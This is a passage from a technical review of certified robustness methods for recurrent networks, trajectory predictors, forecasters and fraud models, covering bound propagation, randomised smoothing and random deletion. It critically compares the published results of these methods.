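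Because the bounds are loose, certified radii are also a doubtful guide to which steps matter most. Ko and colleagues computed a separate radius for each point of a pen stroke and found that early points generally had smaller radii than late ones. They concluded that early points have more influence on the shape of the digit. Ryou and colleagues found the same pattern on image slices but attributed it to the method, because any error in bounding the first slice carries through every later step. Both explanations could be partly right. In the attacks on trajectory models, however, the latest positions usually mattered most, so a small certified radius at an early step could easily mislead someone deciding which inputs to protect.

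### Products of gates

In a plain recurrent cell, each tanh has a single input, so one line above it and one below are enough to bound it. An LSTM also multiplies each of its three gates by another uncertain number, so those products need bounds too.

Each product depends on two inputs, so its graph is a surface and the verifier must bound it with planes instead of lines. The surface for a gate times the old memory is shaped like a saddle, curving up in some directions and down in others, so no plane can follow it closely. An LSTM with 32 units that reads seven steps also has up to 672 of these products, whereas a plain network of the same size has 224 tanh functions.

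Ko and colleagues find each plane by gradient descent, which is slow. For LSTMs with 14 slices, certifying 1,000 images took a day on 16 GPUs, or about 23 minutes of GPU time per image. The experiments on plain networks could run in about ten hours on a single GPU. The LSTMs' certified radii were about as large as the plain networks', so in these tests the gates mainly added computing time.

### Faster and tighter planes

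*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the lines and planes with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each uncertain number as a central value plus error terms that several numbers can share, so the method can track how values move together. For example, if two hidden units are both 1 + 0.1e, where e is the same unknown number between −1 and 1, their difference is exactly 0. The tests included detecting toxic comments, with networks of 32 and 64 units. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that Cert-RNN gave tighter bounds than POPQORN and ran at least 19 times faster.

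Prover, the verifier that Ryou and colleagues built, also uses planes but finds them differently. It picks 100 random points on the surface of a product and uses linear programming, a fast method for problems with linear constraints, to find the closest plane that stays below all of them. The surface may still dip below the plane between those points, so Prover calculates exactly where the largest dip is and lowers the plane by its depth.

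The plane that fits one surface best is not always the best one for the whole network. Prover computes five valid planes for each bound and takes a weighted average, which is also valid. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower limit on the final margin. In a small example from the paper, an LSTM cell has two classes and an input between −1.2 and 1.2. With the best single planes, the lower limit is −0.11, so certification fails even though the cell is robust, because the bounds are too loose. With weighted planes, the limit rises to 0.01 and the cell is certified.

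The researchers compared the methods on ten MNIST images, each cut into seven slices, using an LSTM with 32 units. For changes to the first slice, Prover took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with weighted ones, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of Prover also certified larger changes than POPQORN did. Cert-RNN's speed-up was measured in a different test, so we cannot tell from these figures whether it is faster than Prover.

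Ryou and colleagues also tested changes of up to 0.01 per pixel to all slices at once. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that Prover certified.

| Slices | LSTM layers (32 units each) | Single planes | Weighted planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 56% | 63% |

The weighted planes helped most in the three-layer network. Ryou and colleagues suggest this is because more layers give the method more weights to adjust, but they did not test this. The drop between four and seven slices occurred in both versions.

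Prover could also certify speech classifiers, though only against very small changes. One network recognised 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. Prover certified 46% of the correctly classified recordings against changes of −100 decibels, or at most 1/100,000 of the recording's peak. A standard 16-bit recording has 32,768 levels on each side of zero, so this is about a third of one level even at full volume. The largest changes tested on spoken digits were −70 decibels, or about ten levels at full volume. Weighted planes certified about twice as many recordings as single planes against changes of that size.

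The largest network in these experiments had four LSTM layers of 256 units. It read up to six seconds of motion-sensor data and recognised six activities, such as walking, with 88% accuracy. Prover repeats the calculation for every rival class, so the small number of classes in this test kept the running time down.

### Splitting uncertain neurons

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) start with POPQORN's bounds and refine them only when certification fails. Many of their networks use ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a neuron's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, a single straight line describes ReLU exactly. If the input could be either, ReLU has to be bounded by an upper and a lower line, with a gap between them. For an input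 between −0.04 and 0.09, the lines are 0.028 apart.

The remedy is to split the interval at zero and check each half separately. ReLU is a straight line on each half, so this neuron adds no error. Every possible input to the neuron falls in one of the two halves, so if both pass, the original input is certified.

Lin and Hong illustrate this with assumed numbers. Before the split, the correct class's lower bound is 0.18 and the highest upper bound of any rival is 0.21, so certification fails. After the split, the lower bound is 0.23 and the highest rival upper bound is 0.19 in the positive case, and they are 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative case, so both cases pass.

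Splitting every uncertain ReLU would, in principle, give an exact answer, because the network would be linear in each case and linear programming could solve it. But each split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits could produce about 10¹⁵. Ko and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest harmful change to a ReLU network's input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. For tanh and the sigmoid gates of an LSTM, splitting tightens the lines but never makes them exact. Verifiers for recurrent networks are therefore usually incomplete, including Lin and Hong's, which returns "unknown" when it reaches its limit on splits.

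Lin and Hong choose which neurons to split by estimating how much each hidden value contributes to the correct class's score. They keep the five uncertain neurons with the largest contributions and split the earliest first, since tightening the bounds at an early step helps all the later ones.

They tested the method on 50 inputs per dataset. For each input, they raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then tried splitting at that same ε. The table shows how many of these failures splitting turned into successes, for networks with 32 units. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs, which the networks read as sequences of pixels.

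| Data and network | Shortest sequence tested | Longest sequence tested |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 33 of 47 (8 steps) | 17 of 50 (32 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 28 of 50 (8 steps) | 10 of 50 (32 steps) |
| Pen strokes, ReLU | 24 of 50 (30 steps) | 11 of 50 (45 steps) |
| Pen strokes, tanh | 19 of 50 (30 steps) | 9 of 50 (45 steps) |
| MNIST, LSTM | 14 of 16 (1 step) | 8 of 50 (7 steps) |

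The improvement for each recovered input may be small. An input counts as recovered if splitting certifies it at the first ε where the original bounds failed, so its certified radius might rise only from 0.020 to 0.021. The counts also include inputs that the network classified wrongly.

Recovery was generally lower for longer sequences, because the same number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. In wide networks, it sometimes fell to zero. With 128 units and tanh, splitting recovered none of the 50 pen strokes at 35 or 40 steps. Refinement always increased the running time, and did so more for tanh than for ReLU because the verifier has to compute new lines for tanh in each case.

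### One-step certificates and all-step attacks

*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) argues that a certificate for changes to one step does not protect against an attacker who changes every step. The proof is that the set of all-step changes contains every one-step change and many others, so a certificate for the larger set covers the smaller one, but not the reverse. In the earlier 20-step example with a factor of 0.9, no single shift of 0.05 moved the output by more than 0.05, but 20 shifts together moved it by 0.44. A model with a margin of 0.3 would therefore pass the one-step test but fail under the all-step attack.

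The argument is correct, but the claim that RNN-Guard is the first certified defence against changes to all steps is wrong. POPQORN's formula adds a term for every step, and its MNIST results cover changes to all slices. Prover also certified robustness to changes in all slices at once. The warning does apply to POPQORN's one-step certificates for pen strokes and for words in questions.

RNN-Guard propagates two zonotopes, one slanted and one a plain box, and keeps only the region where they overlap. The tests used LSTMs and GRUs with 32 or 64 units on film and restaurant reviews. For the 32-unit LSTM, adding the box raised the share of film reviews certified from 6.8% to 14.8%, with almost no extra running time. This is the best case and the source of the abstract's "up to 2.18 times". For the GRUs, the increase was about one percentage point or less.

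Zhang, Du and colleagues also used the bounds in training, so that the network learned to keep its certified margins positive. When every number in the word embeddings could change by up to 0.03, 64% to 65% of film reviews were both correctly classified and certified. For most networks trained in other ways, the share was below 10%. The comparison favours RNN-Guard because the shares were measured with its own verifier, and a network trained on one verifier's bounds will usually get its best results with that verifier. On restaurant reviews, training the smaller LSTM this way increased the time for one pass through the data from about two minutes to almost 13 hours, and reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 80% to 72%.

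Another set of results in the paper is hard to reconcile with the certificates. The researchers attacked the trained networks with a tool that searches for the most effective attack on each defence, and measured the share of inputs on which it failed. This share can't be lower than the certified share if both tests use the same networks, inputs and limits. But it was lower for all eight networks in the comparison:

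| Network trained with RNN-Guard | Certified | Withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 32 units, film reviews | 65.3% | 61.4% |
| LSTM, 32 units, film reviews | 65.3% | 56.8% |
| GRU, 32 units, film reviews | 64.6% | 57.9% |
| Plain, 32 units, toxic comments | 76.4% | 36.6% |

The attack may have made changes outside the certified set, the two tests may have differed in some other way, or the verifier may contain a mistake. Zhang, Du and colleagues present the attack results as confirmation of the defence and do not discuss the conflict. Until someone explains it, the certified figures are not safe to rely on. Attacking certified inputs within the stated limits is a useful check for anyone who buys or builds a certified model, because a single success would prove that something is wrong.

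### From benchmarks to deployed models

The table compares the experiments by the data they used and the size of the network.

| Method | Data | Sequence length | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | Image slices, pen strokes, questions | 4 to 14 slices | 128 units |
| Cert-RNN | Text, including toxic comments | length of the text | 64 units |
| Prover | Image slices, speech, motion sensors | 4 or 7 slices, about 15 frames of speech | 4 layers of 256 units |
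| RNN-Guard | Reviews and comments | length of the text | 64 units |
| Lin and Hong | Image slices, pen strokes | up to 45 steps, 7 for LSTMs | 128 units, 32 for LSTMs |

The inputs to trajectory models fall within this range of lengths. The pedestrian models described earlier read eight positions, and the vehicle models tested on Apolloscape read six. Pen strokes are a reasonable stand-in for a path, since both are sequences of movements in two dimensions. But a trajectory model usually reads the paths of several road users at once and combines them, which adds products and other operations for the verifier to bound.

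Bank and forecasting models are further from the benchmarks. The credit-default model in the attack competition read 300 transactions, and several of the attacked forecasters read 96 or 168 values. Certified radii for images had already halved when the number of steps rose from 4 to 14. Longer histories need not be as hard to bound as this suggests if old inputs soon stop affecting the network's output, but a bank wants them to keep affecting it. Many newer payment models are also transformers rather than recurrent networks. The 2022 survey lists DeepT, a verifier for transformers, but Zhang, Du and colleagues consider it extremely hard to extend certified defences to large pretrained transformers such as BERT, whose base version has 110 million parameters.

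The verifiers also consider a different kind of change from the attacks. A limit of 0.01 per pixel describes slight noise in an image, and similar limits could suit errors in a measured position or meter reading. In text experiments, the verifiers allow small shifts in word embeddings, but the attacks described earlier replace or insert whole words or merchant codes.

Trajectory models and forecasters output numbers rather than classes. Ko and colleagues limited their work to classifiers because it is unclear what counts as a mistake in other tasks, and Zhang, Du and colleagues give a similar reason. But bound propagation already produces an upper and a lower limit for each output, which is enough to check, without a correct label, whether a forecast stays within a chosen distance of the original. A model that feeds its own predictions back in as inputs would be harder to certify, because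 each predicted step lengthens the chain of computations that the bounds must pass through.

None of the experiments described here produced a bound-based certificate for a fraud detector, trajectory predictor or forecaster, even a small one, though other work may have. Certified trajectory predictors exist, but they get their guarantees from random sampling.

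## Certificates from random noise and random deletion

Bound propagation follows every operation inside a network, so it is slow for large networks and gives loose bounds for long histories. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs for many randomly altered copies of the input, so it works the same way for an LSTM, a transformer or a model whose weights are secret. The certificate applies to the smoothed model, which combines the outputs for all the copies, but not to the original model.

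### From a vote to a radius

Suppose a model labels a customer's history as fraudulent. The verifier adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the history, runs the model, records the label, and repeats this many times. The smoothed model's answer is the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the label "fraud". In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change to the history with an L2 norm below R can alter the smoothed answer, where:

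R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

The formula works because a change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. After a small shift, the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates "fraud" from "honest" and the cloud moves straight towards it. The cloud's centre starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations inside the fraud region, and the vote is exactly 50% when the centre reaches the boundary. A real model may have a more favourable boundary and withstand larger changes. The proof covers every change within the radius, including changes that do not look like random noise.

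Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it from a finite number of copies. Even if the model classifies all 1,000 copies as fraud, p could be slightly below 1, so the verifier uses a lower confidence bound, a value that p exceeds with a stated confidence. This limits the radius that the verifier can certify, however robust the model is. The table shows the limit at 99.9% confidence.

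| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

Using ten times as many copies raises the ceiling by less than one σ. The ceiling rises in proportion to σ, but more noise also hides more of the information the model needs.

### Bounds on a predicted path

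A trajectory predictor outputs coordinates, so smoothing can't certify it by counting labels. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) adapts two versions of smoothing that bound numerical outputs instead.

The first version averages the noisy predictions. Its bound depends on the full range of values the model can output, which the researchers limit by clipping predictions to the range seen in training. Suppose a coordinate can lie anywhere from −10 to 10 metres, its mean over the noisy copies is 0, and the required radius R is a quarter of σ. The certified range is then about −2 to 2 metres, even if nearly every copy gave a prediction close to 0.

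The second version takes the median and needs no such range. For any change with an L2 norm up to R, the median stays between two quantiles of the original noisy predictions:

lower limit: the quantile at Φ(−R/σ); upper limit: the quantile at Φ(R/σ)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. When R is a quarter of σ, the limits are the 40th and 60th percentiles. If the noisy predictions barely differ, the certified range is narrow. In the experiments, the median gave much tighter bounds than the mean.

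The researchers smoothed four pedestrian predictors using 100 noisy copies of each input and a radius of 0.1 metres. The radius applies to all nine past positions together, so if every position shifts equally, each can move by about 3 centimetres. The table compares ordinary errors with certified ones. The certified final error is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point within the bounds. The certified collision rate is the share of scenes in which a neighbour lies somewhere within the bounds of the predicted path.

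| Predictor | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified final error | Collisions, smoothed | Certified collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 8.0% | 46% |
| Directional-Pooling | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the bounds were wide. For EqMotion, the farthest certified final position was about a metre from the smoothed prediction, ten times the radius of the input change. A car that had to avoid every position within the bounds would often have no free space in a crowd.

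EqMotion was the most accurate predictor, but Directional-Pooling had the lowest certified error. Social Force had the highest certified error, although it predicted few collisions under the transferred attacks described earlier.

Bahari and colleagues narrowed the bounds by adding a denoiser, a second network that cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the predictor. At a final error of 1.2 metres, the denoiser reduced the half-width of the final bound from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. The certificate remains valid because it covers the denoiser and the predictor as one model. In a simulation of a robot crossing a crowd, noisy inputs raised the robot's collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and the denoiser alone brought it down to 15.1%.

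These bounds also depend on which inputs an attacker can change. Certifying against changes to everyone's past path, instead of one person's, raised the half-width from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same accuracy.

When a predictor outputs 20 possible paths, all 20 are certified, and the reported result is the smallest certified final error among them. That error was 1.38 metres, compared with 2.07 metres for a single path. Choosing the best path requires knowing the true future, so a car could compute bounds for all 20 paths but would not know which to rely on.

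Bounds estimated from random copies give only a probabilistic guarantee, a limitation that Bahari and colleagues criticise in an earlier method. Suppose σ is 0.08, the lowest value they used, which makes the upper limit the 89th percentile. With 100 copies, the 89th smallest value could easily fall below the true percentile. To be 99.9% sure of covering it, the verifier would have to use the 99th smallest value, which widens the bound. Each coordinate has two such limits, so a guarantee for the whole path must also allow for many chances of error.

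### Smoothed forecasts

The median rule works for any numerical output, including a load forecast. Suppose a model takes 168 hourly readings, the verifier adds noise with σ = 20 megawatts to each, and the median forecast is 500 megawatts. For a radius of 20 megawatts, the limits on the smoothed forecast are the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts. If these are 488 and 511 megawatts, no change within the radius can move the smoothed forecast outside that range, apart from sampling error. An attacker could change one reading by 20 megawatts or every reading by about 1.5 megawatts.

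The operator does not need to know the true demand to compute this range, but the true demand may lie well outside it.

When a model outputs a distribution, the verifier can either certify a single figure from it, such as the median or the level that demand should exceed one time in ten, or bound how far the whole distribution moves. A guarantee for the median alone would still let an attacker make the forecast look much more or less certain than it should.

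According to Liu and colleagues, Yoon and co-authors applied randomised smoothing to probabilistic forecasts of single time series in 2022 and developed its theory. Liu and colleagues then extended the method to several related series. They report that their defences, including smoothing, were more effective than baseline defences, although smoothing raised the error in some of the tests described earlier. A certificate can still hold when an attack causes a large error, because the attack may exceed the certified radius or the bounds may be wide enough to include that error.

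### A statistical check of an unchanged predictor

Smoothing replaces the predictor with a new one, whereas *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests the original predictor and gives a weaker guarantee.

The method tries thousands of random changes within a set limit and measures how far the predicted path lies from the true one after each. It then fits a linear formula to these distances, with a margin wide enough to cover every sample. The formula's largest value within the limit is easy to compute. If the sum of that value and the margin is below a safety threshold, the predictor passes. If the sum is above the threshold and the method finds a harmful change, the predictor fails. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

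A second version measures the distance from the predictor's original output, so it does not need the true future. It tests whether predictions are stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

The guarantee has two parts. With confidence 1 − η, the formula is wrong by more than its margin for at most a fraction ε of random changes. The required number of samples is:

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

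T is the number of past positions and N is the number of neighbours. The experiments set ε and η to 0.01. Eight past positions require about 4,300 samples for a person walking alone and about 13,900 for a person with three neighbours.

An attacker does not choose changes at random, so an exception for 1% of random changes could leave out the ones an attacker would pick. Eight positions have 16 coordinates, and a random change moves all 16 in their harmful directions only once in 65,536 tries, so the most damaging changes could all fall within the permitted 1%. The linear formula estimates the effect of such extreme changes, but nothing guarantees that the estimate is accurate there. In tests on two of the four predictors, PGD found no harmful change in the cases that passed, which is reassuring but does not prove that none exists.

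The researchers tested 15 paths from ETH and UCY, allowing shifts of up to 3 centimetres in each coordinate. They set a threshold of 1 metre for the ADE of the best of 20 predictions. They found harmful changes on 13 paths for AgentFormer and on only two for MemoNet, which predicts by recalling similar past paths.

The paper describes the method as highly efficient because fitting and checking the formula takes about a second, but collecting the samples can take far longer. Collecting 10,000 samples took about 20 hours for MID, a predictor that builds each path through many small denoising steps. The paper used fewer samples for MID, which weakens the guarantee under its formula.

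### What TrajRS certifies

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to trajectory prediction by classifying each prediction as safe or unsafe. A prediction is safe if its average distance from the true path is below a threshold. The verifier adds noise to the past paths of everyone in the scene, counts how many noisy copies give a safe prediction, and applies the formula R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

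The main experiment tested four predictors (Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MID and MemoNet) on 500 randomly selected samples from two datasets, one combining ETH and UCY and the other made up of paths filmed by drones over Stanford University. Each input had 10,000 noisy copies, the confidence level was 99.9%, and the safety threshold on ETH and UCY was 2 metres. A copy counted as safe if the best of its 20 predicted paths met the threshold.

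The share of samples with a safe prediction and a certificate declined gradually as the required radius grew, then dropped sharply at the maximum radius allowed by σ and the number of copies. Up to that drop, it stayed above the share of samples on which the original predictors withstood PGD. This supports the claim that smoothing improves robustness, but the comparison is uneven because the smoothed model only requires most of its noisy copies to be safe.

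A 2-metre threshold is also loose. The original predictors' best-of-20 ADE was between 0.21 and 0.29 metres, so the threshold is about seven to ten times their usual error. An average error of 2 metres can place a pedestrian in the road when they are actually on the pavement. With σ = 1.0 and unanimous copies, the certified radius is about 3.2 metres, which for one person allows a shift of 1.1 metres at every past position, although a person walks only about half a metre between positions. A test that a predictor can pass after losing that much information is probably too easy.

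A second experiment required every predicted path to be safe, instead of only the best of 20. In practice, a noisy copy passed if the verifier could establish that at least 99% of its predictions were safe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report results for one scene from each dataset, using 1,000 noisy copies and 1,000 predictions per copy. The table gives the certified radii in metres for the ETH and UCY scene, where σ was 0.3.

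| Predictor | Threshold 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The repeated 0.73 is the largest radius the test can certify with 1,000 copies. If all of them are safe, a two-sided confidence interval gives a radius of 2.43σ, which is 0.73 when σ is 0.3. (The one-sided bound described in the paper would give 0.74.) In the Stanford scene, σ was 3 pixels and the radius for MID reached at most 7.29 pixels, which is also 2.43σ. These figures therefore cannot be used to tell whether Trajectron++ or MID is more robust, or how robust either one is beyond this limit.

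MemoNet had the smallest radii here, although it had done best in *TrajPAC*, which tested 15 scenes, including the one in the table. *TrajPAC* allowed shifts of only 3 centimetres and judged the best of 20 paths. A predictor can resist tiny changes and still produce some poor paths under heavy noise, so a ranking from one test may not hold in the other.

If only one person's path changes, a radius of 0.73 metres allows a shift of 0.73/√8, or about 0.26 metres, at each of eight positions. The paper's definition of robustness gives every person a separate radius, but its theorem limits the combined change to all of them. The theorem can still support the definition if the verifier divides the joint radius by the square root of the number of people. With four people in the scene, a joint radius of 0.73 metres guarantees each person a radius of only 0.73/√4, or about 0.37 metres, which allows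 a shift of about 0.13 metres at each position.

The verifier also needs the true future path to decide whether a prediction is safe. A car on the road does not have that path, so the method can audit recorded scenes but cannot certify a new prediction as it is made. The median bounds of Bahari and colleagues can be computed on the road, at least for predictors that output a single path.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the path the smoothed predictor returns will be safe after an attack. The algorithm chooses that path by grouping the predictions from all the noisy copies and picking one from the middle of a group, then checks that it is safe for the original input. An attack could change the groups and the chosen path, and the theorem guarantees only that more than half of the noisy copies would still give safe predictions. In the main experiment, a copy can count as safe because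 one of its 20 paths is good, even if the car plans around a different one.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe their radius as theoretically exact and contrast it with the lower bound from *TrajPAC*. The radius is exact only for the worst model with a given vote, and only if that vote is known. If the vote is estimated, the radius is also a lower bound. They also state that the method of Bahari and colleagues certifies only the best path, but that method certifies every path and then reports the best.

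### The cost in accuracy and time

The effect of smoothing on accuracy varies widely between predictors. The table shows the best-of-20 ADE without an attack, in metres, from the main *TrajRS* experiment on ETH and UCY.

| Noise level | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | MID | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
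| σ = 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| σ = 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that smoothing does not severely reduce accuracy. That holds for Trajectron++ and MID, but MemoNet's error nearly tripled at σ = 1.0. On the Stanford data, MID's error was highest at the lowest noise level, where it rose from 5.87 to 8.56 pixels.

Surprisingly, Trajectron++ predicts better when noise of about a metre hides where the person was walking. The researchers suggest that grouping the predictions removes extreme ones. The score may also favour smoothing, because the smoothed predictor selects 20 representatives from about 200,000 paths and only the one closest to the truth counts. A well-spread set of 20 is likely to include a good path even if most of the others are poor.

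Smoothing can also serve as a defence without a certificate. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) averages the predictions for 20 noisy copies of each input. It tests two vehicle predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on left turns in a driving simulator and on real German roundabouts. The noise is added either to the positions or to the vehicle's controls, such as acceleration. The table shows the ADE in metres for the setting the paper found most reliable for each predictor. The attacks shown were limited to perturbations of 1 metre.

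| Predictor and data | No attack, original | No attack, smoothed | Attack, original | Attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 0.34 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

According to the paper's abstract, robustness improves without a loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the error of Trajectron++ on roundabouts nearly tripled. On left turns, its performance under attack barely improved. The wrong kind of noise also increased errors substantially. Noise of 1 metre on the positions raised ADAPT's error on unattacked left turns from 1.17 to 6.58 metres. Strong noise on the controls roughly doubled the error of Trajectron++ under one roundabout attack, from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

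Training on noisy data helped in some cases. With noise on the controls during both training and use, the error of Trajectron++ on attacked roundabout paths fell to 1.10 metres, still above its error of 0.38 metres on ordinary paths. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues do not make clear whether the attacker knew about the smoothing and adapted to it, and they leave certificates for vehicle predictors to future work.

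The time needed depends on the predictor and the guarantee. Bahari and colleagues ran the 100 copies in parallel on one graphics card, which raised EqMotion's prediction time from 0.07 to 0.10 seconds, and that would be fast enough for many uses on the road. *TrajRS* uses 10,000 copies per input in its main experiment and a million predictions per scene in its stricter one. At the speed measured for MID in *TrajPAC*, 10,000 predictions for each of 500 samples would take more than a year, so *TrajRS* must have sampled much faster. It describes its running time as competitive but gives no figures.

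### Deleting events at random

Random noise works for positions and meter readings, but not for merchant codes or inserted payments. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths a classifier by randomly deleting events instead. The verifier makes many copies of a sequence, deletes each event from each copy with probability q, runs the classifier on what remains, and counts each prediction as one vote.

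The guarantee rests on the chance that deletion removes everything the attacker changed. Suppose a bank's model reads 300 transactions and 99% of the shortened copies vote "fraud". An attacker replaces ten transactions. With probability q¹⁰, a copy loses all ten, and the classifier then sees exactly what it could have seen without the attack. The vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − q¹⁰. To keep a majority, the bank needs:

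0.99 − (1 − q¹⁰) ≥ 0.5, or q¹⁰ ≥ 0.51

This gives a q of about 0.935, so an average copy keeps only about 20 of the 300 transactions.

RS-Del's bound for replacements is the same, so the bank still can't keep more events. The bound also covers any mixture of ten replacements, insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues call it loose, because computing the exact worst case over all such edits is intractable. Their method lets the bank keep slightly more events when the attacker can only add them, and many more when the attacker can only remove them. The table shows the lowest deletion probability that gives a certificate when the original vote is 0.99.

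| Events changed | Replaced | Added | Removed | Transactions kept out of 300, if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 147 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.68 | 20 |

Added events matter most for a bank, since customers can make new payments but cannot erase old ones. Ruling out replacements brings almost no benefit in this example. The subsampling defence from the credit-default competition dropped only 10% of transactions, which is too few to certify a model against even one added event.

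The vote also depends on q. If heavy deletion reduces the original vote from 0.99 to 0.80, the bank needs q¹⁰ ≥ 0.70 to withstand ten replacements. The deletion rate must then rise to about 0.965, which leaves ten or eleven transactions and may reduce the vote further.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection with MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes. Without smoothing, MalConv's accuracy was 98.9% on the first of two datasets. The last column of the table shows the largest radius the formula allows when the model classifies every copy the same way.

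| Bytes deleted | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

As in *TrajRS*, the typical radius is close to the ceiling and mostly reflects the chosen deletion rate. The more informative result is that MalConv stayed accurate after losing 99.5% of a file. At a radius of 128 bytes, 91% of the test files were correctly classified and certified. Accuracy fell more on the second dataset, where deleting 99% of bytes reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

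The researchers also ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them usually changed far more bytes than the certificate covers. Smoothing gave the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, so some protection extended beyond the certified radius, but not against every attack.

A program file can lose most of its bytes because it has so many. Deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte file leaves about 1,250 bytes, but the same rate would leave only one or two of 300 transactions. Credit models might still work with the 20 transactions in the earlier example, because the order of transactions mattered little in the competition, but the malware results cannot show how accurate those models would be.

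Random deletion is also difficult to use in fraud detection if the model must classify the latest payment, because a deletion rate of 0.935 removes that payment from more than nine copies in ten. The bank would have to exempt the payment from deletion, and the certificate would then cover changes to the history but not to the payment itself.

A bank could delete fewer events by protecting only its "fraud" decisions, since fraudsters want a fraudulent history to look honest and few people want the reverse. Huang and colleagues allow a different voting threshold for each class. In their malware tests, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same overall accuracy. If a bank raised an alarm whenever 10% of the copies voted "fraud", an original fraud vote of 0.99 would withstand ten added payments with a q of about 0.80. Each copy would keep about 60 transactions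 instead of 20, but the lower threshold could also flag many more honest customers.

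## Which real attacks a certificate covers

The certificates in the last two sections cover shifts of limited size or a limited number of edits. Some documented attacks fit within such limits, but many do not. The table compares each kind of attack with the certificates available for it. A missing certified size means that none of the studies described so far reports one, though other work may.

| Attack | Size in the documented cases | Does a certificate exist? | Certified size |
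|---|---|---|---|
| Appended transactions | 1 to 10 payments | Yes, for sequence classifiers, as a number of edits | Median of 68 bytes in program files with 99% deletion; none for payments |
| Altered summary features | 5 to 20 payments per customer | For the features, usually in a norm, but not for the payments behind them | None |
| Repeated attempts | 5 to 20 payments per customer, or up to 4,000 trial payments | No, each certificate covers one decision | None |
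| Shifted positions of one or several agents | Up to 0.2 m per position for pedestrians, 1 m for vehicles | Yes, for pedestrians, in the L2 norm over all positions that may change | Bahari and colleagues: 0.1 m. Zhang, Jin and colleagues: up to 0.73 m in a strict test on one scene |
| Altered neighbouring series | 1 to 9 other series | Smoothing can provide one, in the L2 norm over all readings | None |
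| Falsified sensor output | Cardboard beside a parked car | Not for the whole chain from sensor to prediction | None |

### Shifted positions and altered series

The pedestrian attack by Saadatnejad and colleagues could shift each past position by up to 0.2 metres. Over eight positions, that is an L2 norm of up to 0.2 × √8, or about 0.57 metres. The radius of 0.1 metres is too small to cover this attack. The radius of 0.73 metres is large enough if only one person's path changes, but not if four people's paths all change by that much.

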